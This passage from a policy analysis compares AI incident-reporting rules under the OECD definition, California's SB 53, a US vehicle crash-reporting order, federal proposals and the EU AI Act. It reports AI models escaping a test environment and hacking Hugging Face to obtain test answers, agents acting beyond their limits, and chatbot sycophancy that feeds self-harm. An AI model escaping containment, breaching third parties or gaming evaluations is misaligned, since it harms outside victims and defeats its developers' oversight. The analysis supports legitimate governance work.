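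The wording also has a gap. If an ordinary user innocently asks an agent to do something its operator has forbidden, and the agent does it, neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. Under a literal reading, the action was uninstructed, even though the user asked for it.

Suppose hiring software screens 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women, and selects 400 of the men but only 300 of the women for interviews. It rejected 700 women, but would have rejected only 600 at the men's rate. About 100 women therefore missed an interview because of the bias, but nobody can tell which ones. No single rejection looks like an incident, and the software did what its operator asked.

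The OECD's phrase "series of events" covers this, but it doesn't establish when the incident began. The incident could date from the first unfair rejection, from the point when the gap became too large to be chance, or from when somebody measured it. If a law's reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, only the last date matters, and nobody may ever measure the gap. In such cases, nobody can report the incident until a bias audit or an impact assessment detects it.

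Suppose a person confides in a chatbot for months, grows increasingly hopeless, and dies by suicide. The harm is certain, but the chatbot's role in it is not clear, because illness, isolation and other events may have mattered more. The phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" in the OECD's definition of an incident requires the chatbot to have made some difference, but not to have been the main cause. A report on the OECD's form could list the chatbot as a contributing factor, or list a failure to act if the chatbot never directed the person to help. Raunak and Cihon list excessive agreeableness that encourages delusions or self-harm as a type of malfunction.

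Because the OECD counts psychological harm, the incident may have started months before the death, with the conversations that made the person's mental health worse. The company has those conversations but may not learn of the death until a relative contacts it. If a law required proof of causation first, reports would arrive years late. Requiring only an allegation would bring in some cases in which the chatbot made no difference, but that is a smaller problem for early warning than late reports, provided that a report doesn't count as an admission of fault.

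### The case for reporting near misses

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends making near misses reportable by law, along with events during training, testing and internal use. Kara observes that the public learned of that year's incidents involving AI agents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and disclosures by AI developers. Because several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, this suggests that those laws have important gaps.

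California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no agent breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the three state laws. Regulators can't learn much from a reporting duty that produces no reports in such an eventful year.

Near misses also provide evidence sooner because they are more common than serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents get past a certain type of control 50 times a year and that one case in 100 causes serious harm. A regulator that counts only serious harm will see one case every two years on average. If developers introduce a safeguard that halves the number of cases, this regulator will need decades to notice, while one that counts every case will see the total fall from about 50 to about 25 in the first year.

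This works only if minor and serious events have the same causes. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, made a similar argument about factories in 1931, estimating 300 accidents without injury for every major injury. Later safety researchers challenged his data and pointed out that preventing small accidents does not always prevent deaths, which can have different causes.

For AI agents, the assumption looks reasonable for some risks. The model that filed visa applications and the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face both went beyond their test environments while pursuing a task. The assumption looks much weaker for a model that deliberately hides what it is doing, because there would be few near misses to count.

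### The volume objection

The main objection to counting near misses is that there would be too many for reviewers to handle. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a September 2026 Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. "Reasonably foreseeable" could cover a large share of them, since almost any uninstructed action might have led to something worse. Apollo Research describes a similar trade-off between a narrow definition, which misses threats, and a broad one, which creates needless work. It adds that a complicated definition causes delay, because people spend time deciding whether it applies.

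The choice of threshold matters a great deal. In a hypothetical year, agents take 20,000 uninstructed actions, and 40 of these reveal a weakness that regulators did not know about.

| What companies must report | Reports | Reports that reveal a new weakness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm only | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Any harm to an outsider | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Any harm to an outsider, and near misses | 600 | 34 | 6% |
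| Every uninstructed action | 20,000 | 40 | 0.2% |

The narrowest rule has the best share but misses 36 of the 40 weaknesses. The broadest rule would reveal all 40, but only if someone read every report. If one reviewer can read 400 reports a year properly, a team of five can read 2,000. The team could read all 600 reports under the near-miss rule and find 34 weaknesses. Under the broadest rule, it could read only a tenth of the reports. If it chose them at random, it would find about four weaknesses, no more than under the narrowest rule.

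A team that can read at least about 265 of the 600 reports finds more weaknesses under the near-miss rule than under the rule on harm to outsiders. A smaller team that can't read that many does better under the narrower rule. The benefit of the near-miss rule also depends on how many near-miss reports reveal a weakness. If only 18 of the 600 reports did, the rule would add 540 reports and the team would find only three more weaknesses.

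The number of reports is a good reason not to require companies to report everything, but a weaker reason to reject a near-miss rule if the rule defines near misses clearly and the authority has enough staff. Companies could send full reports on incidents immediately and a short list of near misses each month. The authority would then pick a few near misses to examine, and would not have to pick them at random.

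### The American crash-reporting order

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has used a similar two-speed system for automated vehicles. Its Standing General Order of June 2021 required carmakers and operators to report certain crashes involving driverless cars or cars with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises.

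Under the order, a company had to determine only whether the software had been switched on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash, not whether it was to blame. Companies had to report a crash within a day if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. For driverless cars, they also had to send a monthly report of crashes that caused only minor damage.

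The first batch of data, to May 2022, contained 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving driverless systems. Of the 130, 108 injured nobody. The driverless reports let the regulator see how these cars behaved in ordinary collisions, although someone counting only serious harm could call most of the reports noise.

In 2025 the regulator raised the threshold for reporting crashes and gave companies five days instead of one to report serious ones. Minor crashes of driverless cars now had to be reported only if the damage was likely to exceed $1,000, and driver-assistance crashes no longer had to be reported if the only reason for doing so was that a vehicle was towed. The Transportation Department presented this as cutting red tape. Some of the lost reports were probably trivial, but a car can also need a tow after a fast collision that happened to hurt nobody, which a safety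 regulator would want to study.

The change also made crash counts from before and after June 2025, when the new rules took effect, hard to compare. If reports of driver-assistance crashes fell after that date, the fall could reflect safer cars or the exclusion of crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed. Anyone comparing the two periods has to remove those tow-only crashes from the earlier one first. The same problem will arise whenever lawmakers adjust the thresholds in AI incident laws, so it would help if reports recorded the facts behind each trigger separately.

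Even the original order did not cover near misses. If a driverless car ran a red light without hitting anything, there was no crash to report. But the order's method could work for near misses, because a rule can define them by visible facts too. For AI agents, a rule could require a report whenever an agent sends anything to an outside system that is not on its approved list. The first visa application would have met that test in May, and no one would have had to decide whether one incomplete form was significant.

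## Which frontier-model incidents US law requires to be reported

The laws of California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" partly by what an event shows about the risk of a catastrophe. Frontier developers therefore have a harder time deciding whether to report an event than carmakers, who can decide from visible facts whether to report a crash.

### The four categories

Arnold and Llerena write that the three laws define a critical safety incident identically. Fischer and Presta call the definitions essentially the same. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the term covers four kinds of event:

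1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

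The first three categories require actual harm, but the amount required varies widely. If a developer lost control of a model and it broke one person's arm, the developer would have to report it. If the model instead destroyed $900 million of other companies' data, neither the second nor the third category would apply. The third would not apply because nobody was hurt, and the second would not apply because a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty under the first category until somebody was injured.

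The second category may cover some incidents that cause fewer than 50 casualties and less than $1 billion in damage. Suppose a model helped someone release a chemical weapon that could have killed hundreds of people but injured only three. A lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised and caused harm, so the incident must be reported. Arnold and Llerena read the category as requiring 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a developer's lawyers would probably agree with them.

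That leaves the fourth category for almost every event that injures nobody.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safety filters to measure the models' full ability, and had confined them to a test environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models escaped from that environment. They inferred that Hugging Face probably held the solutions to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

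Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July. It could tell that an AI agent had run the attack from start to finish, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only after that announcement, and on 21 July it disclosed that the agents were its own. The agents had reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and service credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the models it offers to the public.

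Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the first three categories do not apply.

### The breach and the fourth category

Arnold and Llerena divide the fourth category into three elements, and an event must meet all three. The table gives the main argument on each side.

| Element | The breach meets it | The breach does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer, to subvert its controls or monitoring | The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers | The models used every available means to solve the task, and public accounts do not show that they tried to hide this |
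| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test was about attack skills in a closed environment, and OpenAI did not design it to produce an attack on a real company | The breach happened during a test that encouraged hacking, with safety filters off |
| Demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Models that can hack without human help can do more damage | Most improvements in AI models have that effect, and this breach was a long way from mass injury or $1 billion in damage |

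The second element is the easiest to meet. The first is harder to meet than it appears, because the statute requires deception that subverts controls. The models got out by exploiting a software flaw, which resembles a break-in more than a deception. Passing off stolen answers as their own would have been deceptive, but the aim was a better score. But testing a model is one way of monitoring it, so corrupting the results might count as subverting controls.

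Arnold and Llerena consider the third element the most difficult, but there is a stronger argument for it than they give. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. It fell short of the definition only in scale, but the fourth category concerns increased risk rather than actual losses.

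But the statute does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. The breach surely showed a higher risk than OpenAI had assumed the day before, though maybe not a higher one than any other frontier model would pose with its filters off.

Because all three elements must be met, moderate doubts about each can make a duty to report unlikely. If a company's lawyers gave the elements a 50%, 80% and 30% chance of being met, and treated them as independent, they would put the chance of a duty to report at 12%.

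California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York and Illinois would presumably reach the same result with the same definition.

Other incidents look no more likely to qualify. Fischer and Presta describe an OpenAI agent that breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and a Google model that hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Neither incident is known to have injured anyone, so both would have to meet the same three elements.

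California can also get information by subpoena. Its attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena can demand far more than an incident report contains, but officials must first know that something happened.

### Knowing the answer before reporting

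The breach illustrates Arnold and Llerena's objection that applying the test requires the information a report is meant to provide. Nobody can decide whether the models deceived OpenAI without finding out whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The risk would be easier to judge with information about how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how much they differed from the public versions, and how much work it took to stop them. OpenAI still described its findings as preliminary on 21 July.

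OpenAI could investigate these questions, and later let METR do so too, but California had no report to start from. If a developer decides that an event doesn't have to be reported, officials may never learn that there was a decision to review.

SB 53 lets a developer report incomplete facts and amend the report later, but the developer must still classify the event, because every report must explain why the incident qualifies. To report a doubtful case as a precaution, a developer would have to state that its model had deceived it and had demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe. Few company lawyers would want to sign that statement while the investigation was still open.

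The definition also fits poorly with the California Legislature's stated purpose. In its findings, the Legislature calls timely reports essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", but an emerging risk has usually not yet killed or injured anyone.

However, a broader definition would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI could not have reported the incident before 16 July, because it did not yet know what its models had done. Since SB 53 requires only a short description, the report might have contained less than OpenAI published voluntarily five days later. A broader definition would matter more when no victim notices the incident, or when the developer would rather not disclose it.

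Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much the government or the public could learn about risk from an event. They suggest requiring reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Developers would have to report deception or loss of control, but an event could require a report without involving either. They would also have to report the theft of a model, even if it had harmed no one. Arnold and Llerena would use the narrower categories only in laws that require more burdensome disclosures.

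Some of these triggers are also vague. A company testing its models' hacking skills could say that it had expected a successful hack. A security failure is easier to recognise because it depends on whether a model left its test environment.

### The case for a narrow trigger

Business groups asked California for a narrow definition while the bill was before the legislature, and some of their reasons were good. *SB 53*, a July 2025 bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces several of their letters. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that companies could be investigated for what a model might enable rather than for anything it had done. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers". It also objected that a developer can't report on incidents in products that other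 companies have built with its model, because it doesn't control those products.

Legal certainty is the best of these reasons, especially with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The first and third categories are fairly clear because a company can usually tell whether someone has died, although the statute does not define "loss of control". But the fourth category is narrow and uncertain. Legislators narrowed it by adding the words about materially increased catastrophic risk, which are probably the vaguest in the definition.

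Cost is a weaker reason. A report only has to include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Investigating the event costs much more, but a responsible developer would do that anyway. The uncertain wording also adds legal costs, because lawyers have to analyse each borderline event.

A better argument for removing property damage is that it avoids trivial reports. The July 2025 bill covered any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. If an agent ignored its instructions and bought a customer the wrong plane ticket, its developer might have had to report that to the state. But legislators could have solved this by setting a minimum loss of, say, $100,000, instead of removing property damage from the category altogether.

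### How SB 53 became so narrow

State Senator Scott Wiener's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, would have required safety protocols, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest models regardless of how people used them. He then asked experts for recommendations. Their June 2025 report favoured mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice, but its definition of an incident narrowed between July and September 2025.

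| Category | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, alteration or theft | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm from a risk of more than 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Harm from a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
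| Deception | Deceptive techniques outside an evaluation designed to elicit them | The same, but only if they demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that legislators made these and other cuts "to address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry. They strengthened it in one respect, by halving the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe.

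The July wording would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's models escaped its control and Hugging Face had to pay to bring in forensic specialists and replace credentials. A lawyer might dispute whether those costs count as damage to "rights in money or property", but that test is much easier to meet than the one in the final law.

Pho reports that Wiener considers the narrower law a mistake and thinks Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. But SB 1047 might not have covered the breach. The bill did not require deception, but it applied only to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about risk.

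In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. One of its contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had helped lead the expert group whose advice SB 53 follows.

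Changing the threshold would probably require a new law. Under SB 53, the state's technology department will recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

### The federal demand for disclosure

There is no general federal duty to report, so developers face only older rules on particular kinds of damage. Merken and Scarcella explain that a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. But Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data. When an attack does, the duty to notify may fall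 on the breached company, because it held the data.

The White House tried to fill this gap on 9 October 2026, after Anthropic had told it about the visa applications and other incidents. President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in a statement that developers "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers.

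The demand's legal force is doubtful. The statement cites no statute and, as Curi and colleagues point out, doesn't make clear how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, apparently the White House accord of 29 September. But Trump has called that accord "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which suggests it isn't legally binding. The demand also applies to all AI companies, but the accord can't bind those that didn't sign it.

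The statement does not define an incident either. The phrase "incidents involving their models" could cover nearly all of the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating in September, so a developer that wanted to comply would have to choose its own threshold. The federal government may also be unable to enforce this very broad demand. California's reporting duty is enforceable, but no known breakout has clearly triggered it.

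Companies may comply anyway, since few would want a public fight with the White House. The government might also be able to act through the Federal Trade Commission, whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force. Merken and Scarcella note that the commission can pursue companies that mislead people about safety by concealing known dangers. If a developer promised to disclose incidents and then hid one, the commission might treat that as deception. A developer that had made no such promise would be harder to pursue.

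The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan reports that it did not discuss new laws or rules, but that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

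A clause in SB 53 could give a federal reporting standard some legal force. It lets California's emergency office designate a federal law, regulation or even guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead of California's. If it does so and fails to meet that standard, it breaks California law.

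The voluntary federal guidance on control incidents covers far more events than SB 53, so developers might be allowed to follow it instead if California's Office of Emergency Services found its reporting standards strict enough. But they would have little reason to choose the broader duty unless they were already reporting to the federal government and wanted to avoid reporting twice.

### Proposals in Congress

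Only one of the bills that Merken and Scarcella describe directly addresses reporting before harm occurs. It would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, and its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". On that description, reporting would not require evidence that the model had deceived anyone or increased the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach would probably count, although a company could argue that its models were pursuing a higher test score rather than trying to evade oversight.

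Three larger proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. They differ in how the government would be likely to learn about an event like the July breach:

| Proposal | Distinctive measure | Likely effect in a case like the July breach |
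|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A federal regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | Depends on what the regulator asks companies to tell it |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Approval might come too late, because one of the models was still unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for unintended actions that harm outsiders | Evaluators might see the event themselves, and Hugging Face might have a claim against OpenAI |

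Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would depend least on a company's own judgement of what counts as an incident. But an evaluator inside OpenAI in July might not have noticed the breach before Hugging Face did, since OpenAI's own staff missed it. Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so if California restored its July 2025 wording, developers would have to follow it even after Congress passed one of them.

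## What counts as a serious incident under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duty to report depends on the harm an event has already caused, which can be as limited as one person's hospital stay. In the United States, the duty often depends on what an event shows about the risk of a catastrophe. The European definition therefore covers many more everyday systems than the three state laws do, but it may not cover an AI agent that escapes its test environment and injures nobody.

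### Where the reports go

The Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software or the housing agency's scoring tool, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible fixes, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

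The Digital Omnibus added an exception to Article 73. If one company builds both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the company reports incidents involving that system to the AI Office. The same goes for high-risk systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Companies still report incidents involving some systems, including those that run critical infrastructure, to national authorities.

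If OpenAI sold benefits-scoring software based on its own model, it would report wrongful benefit suspensions to the AI Office, but a small firm selling similar software based on the same model would report to a national authority. The AI Office must pass the information on to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the affected families live.

### Four kinds of harm

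Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

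The Act's wording is close to the OECD's definition of a serious incident but leaves out harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property law. It also leaves out hazards and near misses.

The Act does not define the word "incident" on its own. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples. Almost any error would qualify, so whether an event is reportable depends almost entirely on the list of harms. One wrong flag by the housing software is an incident, but the provider has to report it only if it leads to a listed harm.

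The Commission sets a fairly low bar for harm to health. Harm counts as serious if it leads to a hospital stay, a temporary loss of a bodily function, or extra treatment to prevent such a loss. A psychological illness counts if it keeps someone from normal daily activities. If a wrongful suspension drove a claimant into severe depression, the provider might have to report it.

The standard for infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption has to be irreversible as well as serious. If an AI system cut off a city's electricity and engineers restored it three days later, the blackout itself would probably not qualify, though any deaths it caused would. A system that erased the only copy of a civil registry would qualify.

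For property, the Commission's main test is whether the owner can still use it for its intended purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Commission also considers whether the loss is permanent and how it affects people's livelihoods. These criteria suit physical damage, such as a flooded workshop, better than stolen data or a missed rent payment.

### A scan that a doctor trusts

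Suppose software that reads chest scans marks a patient as low risk, although the scan shows an early tumour. The doctor relies on the result and sends the patient home. Eight months later the tumour has spread and the patient needs a major operation. The software did not harm the patient directly, because the doctor made the decision, but the word "indirectly" in the Act's definition covers such cases. The Commission uses very similar examples.

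The wrong result is a misclassification and the operation is a serious harm, so the remaining question is whether the two are linked. The Commission's basic test is whether the harm would have happened without the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors working alone spot 70 of every 100 tumours like this one, but only 20 when the software has labelled the patient low risk. With the wrong result they miss 80 tumours, 30 of which they would have missed anyway. The software accounts for the other 50 of the 80, so there is a 63% chance that this patient's tumour was missed because of it.

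If the tumours were fainter and doctors alone spotted only 40 of them, the software would account for 20 of the 80 missed tumours, or 25%. It is unclear whether the provider would then have to report. Under Article 73, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link is enough. The Commission's draft repeats that phrase but also mentions a stricter standard, under which the harm must more likely than not have been avoidable.

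The choice of standard matters because each case is assessed separately. Under the stricter standard, the provider could know of all 80 missed tumours, know that its software had caused about 20 of the misses, and still not have to report any of them. An authority that wanted early warning of a faulty product would prefer the Act's own wording.

The Commission also excludes harm from a user's unexpected mistakes or from a use that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen. This exclusion might cover harm from a hospital using software designed for adults on newborns, but it would not cover harm from a doctor trusting a wrong result, because over-reliance on AI is a known danger under the Act's rules on human oversight.

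Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* rightly criticises the draft for assuming a single system, a single failure and a simple cause. Suppose a bank runs two AI checks on loan applicants, and both wrongly reject the same person. Under the Commission's test, neither system caused the harm, because the other would have rejected the application anyway.

### What other reporting laws leave over

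The missed tumour would probably not lead to a report under the AI Act. Software that diagnoses patients is usually a medical device, and EU medical device law has its own reporting duty. To avoid double reporting, Article 73 limits the AI Act's reporting duty for medical devices to infringements of fundamental rights.

Article 73 applies the same limit to providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties. The Commission's draft would apply this limit to AI in critical infrastructure, and to credit scoring and insurance pricing by financial companies. Article 73 does not cover AI in cars, aircraft or ships. The draft lists machinery as covered, but the Omnibus has since moved it into the same group as cars and aircraft.

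For hospitals, banks and power networks, violations of fundamental rights are therefore the main harm that providers still have to report under the AI Act. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that manages power shortages might keep cutting off poor neighbourhoods because it uses a proxy for household income. In another, an insurer's software might infer customers' genetic conditions from their pharmacy purchases and raise their premiums.

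The Commission's draft may limit reporting on infrastructure too much. Article 73 limits the duty only for providers that are subject to equivalent rules, but EU laws on critical infrastructure mostly impose their duties on operators, such as a power company. If the company that supplies the power company's software has no such duty, a literal reading of Article 73 would require it to report all four kinds of harm. The draft would require it to report only rights infringements. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's instruction that suppliers treat a disruption as a serious incident if the operator has reported it, an AI system caused it and it is irreversible.

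### Infringements of fundamental rights

The clause on fundamental rights does not contain the word "serious". Read literally, it would require a report if hiring software rejected one woman because of her sex, since that breaches EU equality law. The Commission rejects this reading, arguing that Article 73 is about serious incidents, so providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere" with rights protected by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale".

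The draft's three examples are recruitment software that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods or whose names come from a certain region, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

Authorities could not deal with a report on every biased rejection, so some filter is necessary. But the Act does not mention scale, which is a poor measure of how bad an infringement is. If a face-recognition system wrongly matched a man to a murder suspect and the police held him for a week, the infringement would be serious even though it affected only one person. The Commission could have adopted the test in the OECD's definition, a "serious violation" of human rights, which would cover his case.

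The draft is also inconsistent on this point. The Commission's example of indirect causation is a credit-scoring system that wrongly flags one person as unreliable, so that the person does not get a loan. Under the Commission's own criteria, the provider would apparently not have to report this, because the refusal involves no death, disruption of infrastructure or serious damage to property, and a single refusal is not large in scale.

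A provider also has to reach a legal conclusion before it can report an infringement. In the housing case, that conclusion could depend on who the claimants with irregular wages are. EU law bans racial discrimination in social benefits and housing, but its ban on disability discrimination mainly covers employment. The provider would therefore have a strong reason to report if most of the wrongly suspended claimants came from an ethnic minority, but if most were disabled, it would have to find another obligation that the suspensions breached, perhaps in data protection law. It is also unclear whether several hundred families in one city amount to a large scale.

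The provider would also often be reporting its own customer for breaking the law, since the employer or agency that uses the software usually makes the unlawful decision. A company will probably find it easier to report a faulty lift, because it can do so without accusing anyone else.

### A draft without a final version

The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft in late September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). When it proposed the Omnibus later that month, it still listed the guidance as under preparation.

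*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), still described the guidance as a draft in August 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Nobody outside the Commission therefore knows whether the final version will keep the large-scale test. The draft is unfinished, with empty brackets where some examples should be.

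The delay does little harm for now. Latvijas Banka tells companies that the reporting duty starts together with the postponed high-risk rules, which supports the view that Article 73 does not yet bind anyone. But providers have to build their monitoring systems before then, and to do that they need to know what to look for.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 uses the term "serious incident" for general-purpose models, but Article 3(49) defines it only for AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when a company adds other components, such as a user interface. The Commission acknowledges this gap in its draft guidance on Article 73 and refers model providers to the Code of Practice and to separate guidelines.

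Signatories to the Code must report serious cybersecurity breaches as well as the four harms listed in the Act. These breaches include cyberattacks involving their model and the theft of its weights, even if the model itself copied them out. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting incidents involving models with systemic risk, including these breaches, with guidance on what a report should contain.

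It is uncertain whether a company that ignored the Code's addition would break the law. The Act that the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted lists four harms. The Commission cannot add a fifth by approving a voluntary code or publishing a form, because neither can amend a regulation. If the Commission fined a company for failing to report a cybersecurity breach, the company could argue in court that the Act did not require a report.

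The Commission could reasonably reply that the Act does not define a serious incident for models, so the Code is arguably interpreting the term rather than widening it. Article 55 also requires providers to protect their models and infrastructure against cyber threats, so lawmakers presumably wanted to hear about serious breaches. This reply is stronger against a company that has signed the Code, such as OpenAI, than against one that has not, such as Meta, which declined to sign in 2025.

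### The Hugging Face breach and the research exemption

In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, running code on 41 production servers and downloading four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. This is easy to classify under the Code because it is a serious cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense of the term.

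The breach at Hugging Face fits the Act's four harms less well. Nobody was hurt, and although Hugging Face had to pay for the clean-up, it could still use its servers. A breach that exposed personal data might infringe data protection law, but the Commission would have to show that the infringement was on a large scale.

A more basic dispute is whether the Act applied to the test at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The digital policy expert Anselm Küsters argued in August, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting rules, because the evaluation was internal and the model that escaped was unreleased. He adds that the duties in Article 55 apply only to providers of models on the market. In October, Bastians and Herbosch concluded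 that the breach was reportable, but warned that future incidents may not be.

Arnold and Llerena note that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack alongside the unreleased model, which is the best argument that the incident was reportable. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* treats Sol as a model with systemic risk. If Sol was already on the EU market when the test took place, an exemption for testing before release does not cover it. By the same reasoning, a future incident involving only unreleased models might not be reportable.

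OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was the main driver of the intrusion. That does not rule out a duty to report, because an indirect contribution by Sol would be enough. But Sol did not cause the breach under the Commission's test if the unreleased model would have broken in without any help, and the public accounts do not show whether it would have.

Another argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents had plainly left the laboratory once they were attacking a real company. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act should not create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out. This is persuasive about the Act's purpose, but the Act's wording supports it less. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data on whether it meets the rules.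 OpenAI had tried to keep its models contained, and nobody intended them to attack Hugging Face.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including testing of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing the model on the market. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because it excuses purely internal use only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. But if ordinary testing counted as placing a model on the market, an exemption for testing before that point would cover almost nothing.

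The Commission plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that this "is not enough for legal certainty". His objection is practical, because a company that discovers a breach has only days to decide whether to report it.

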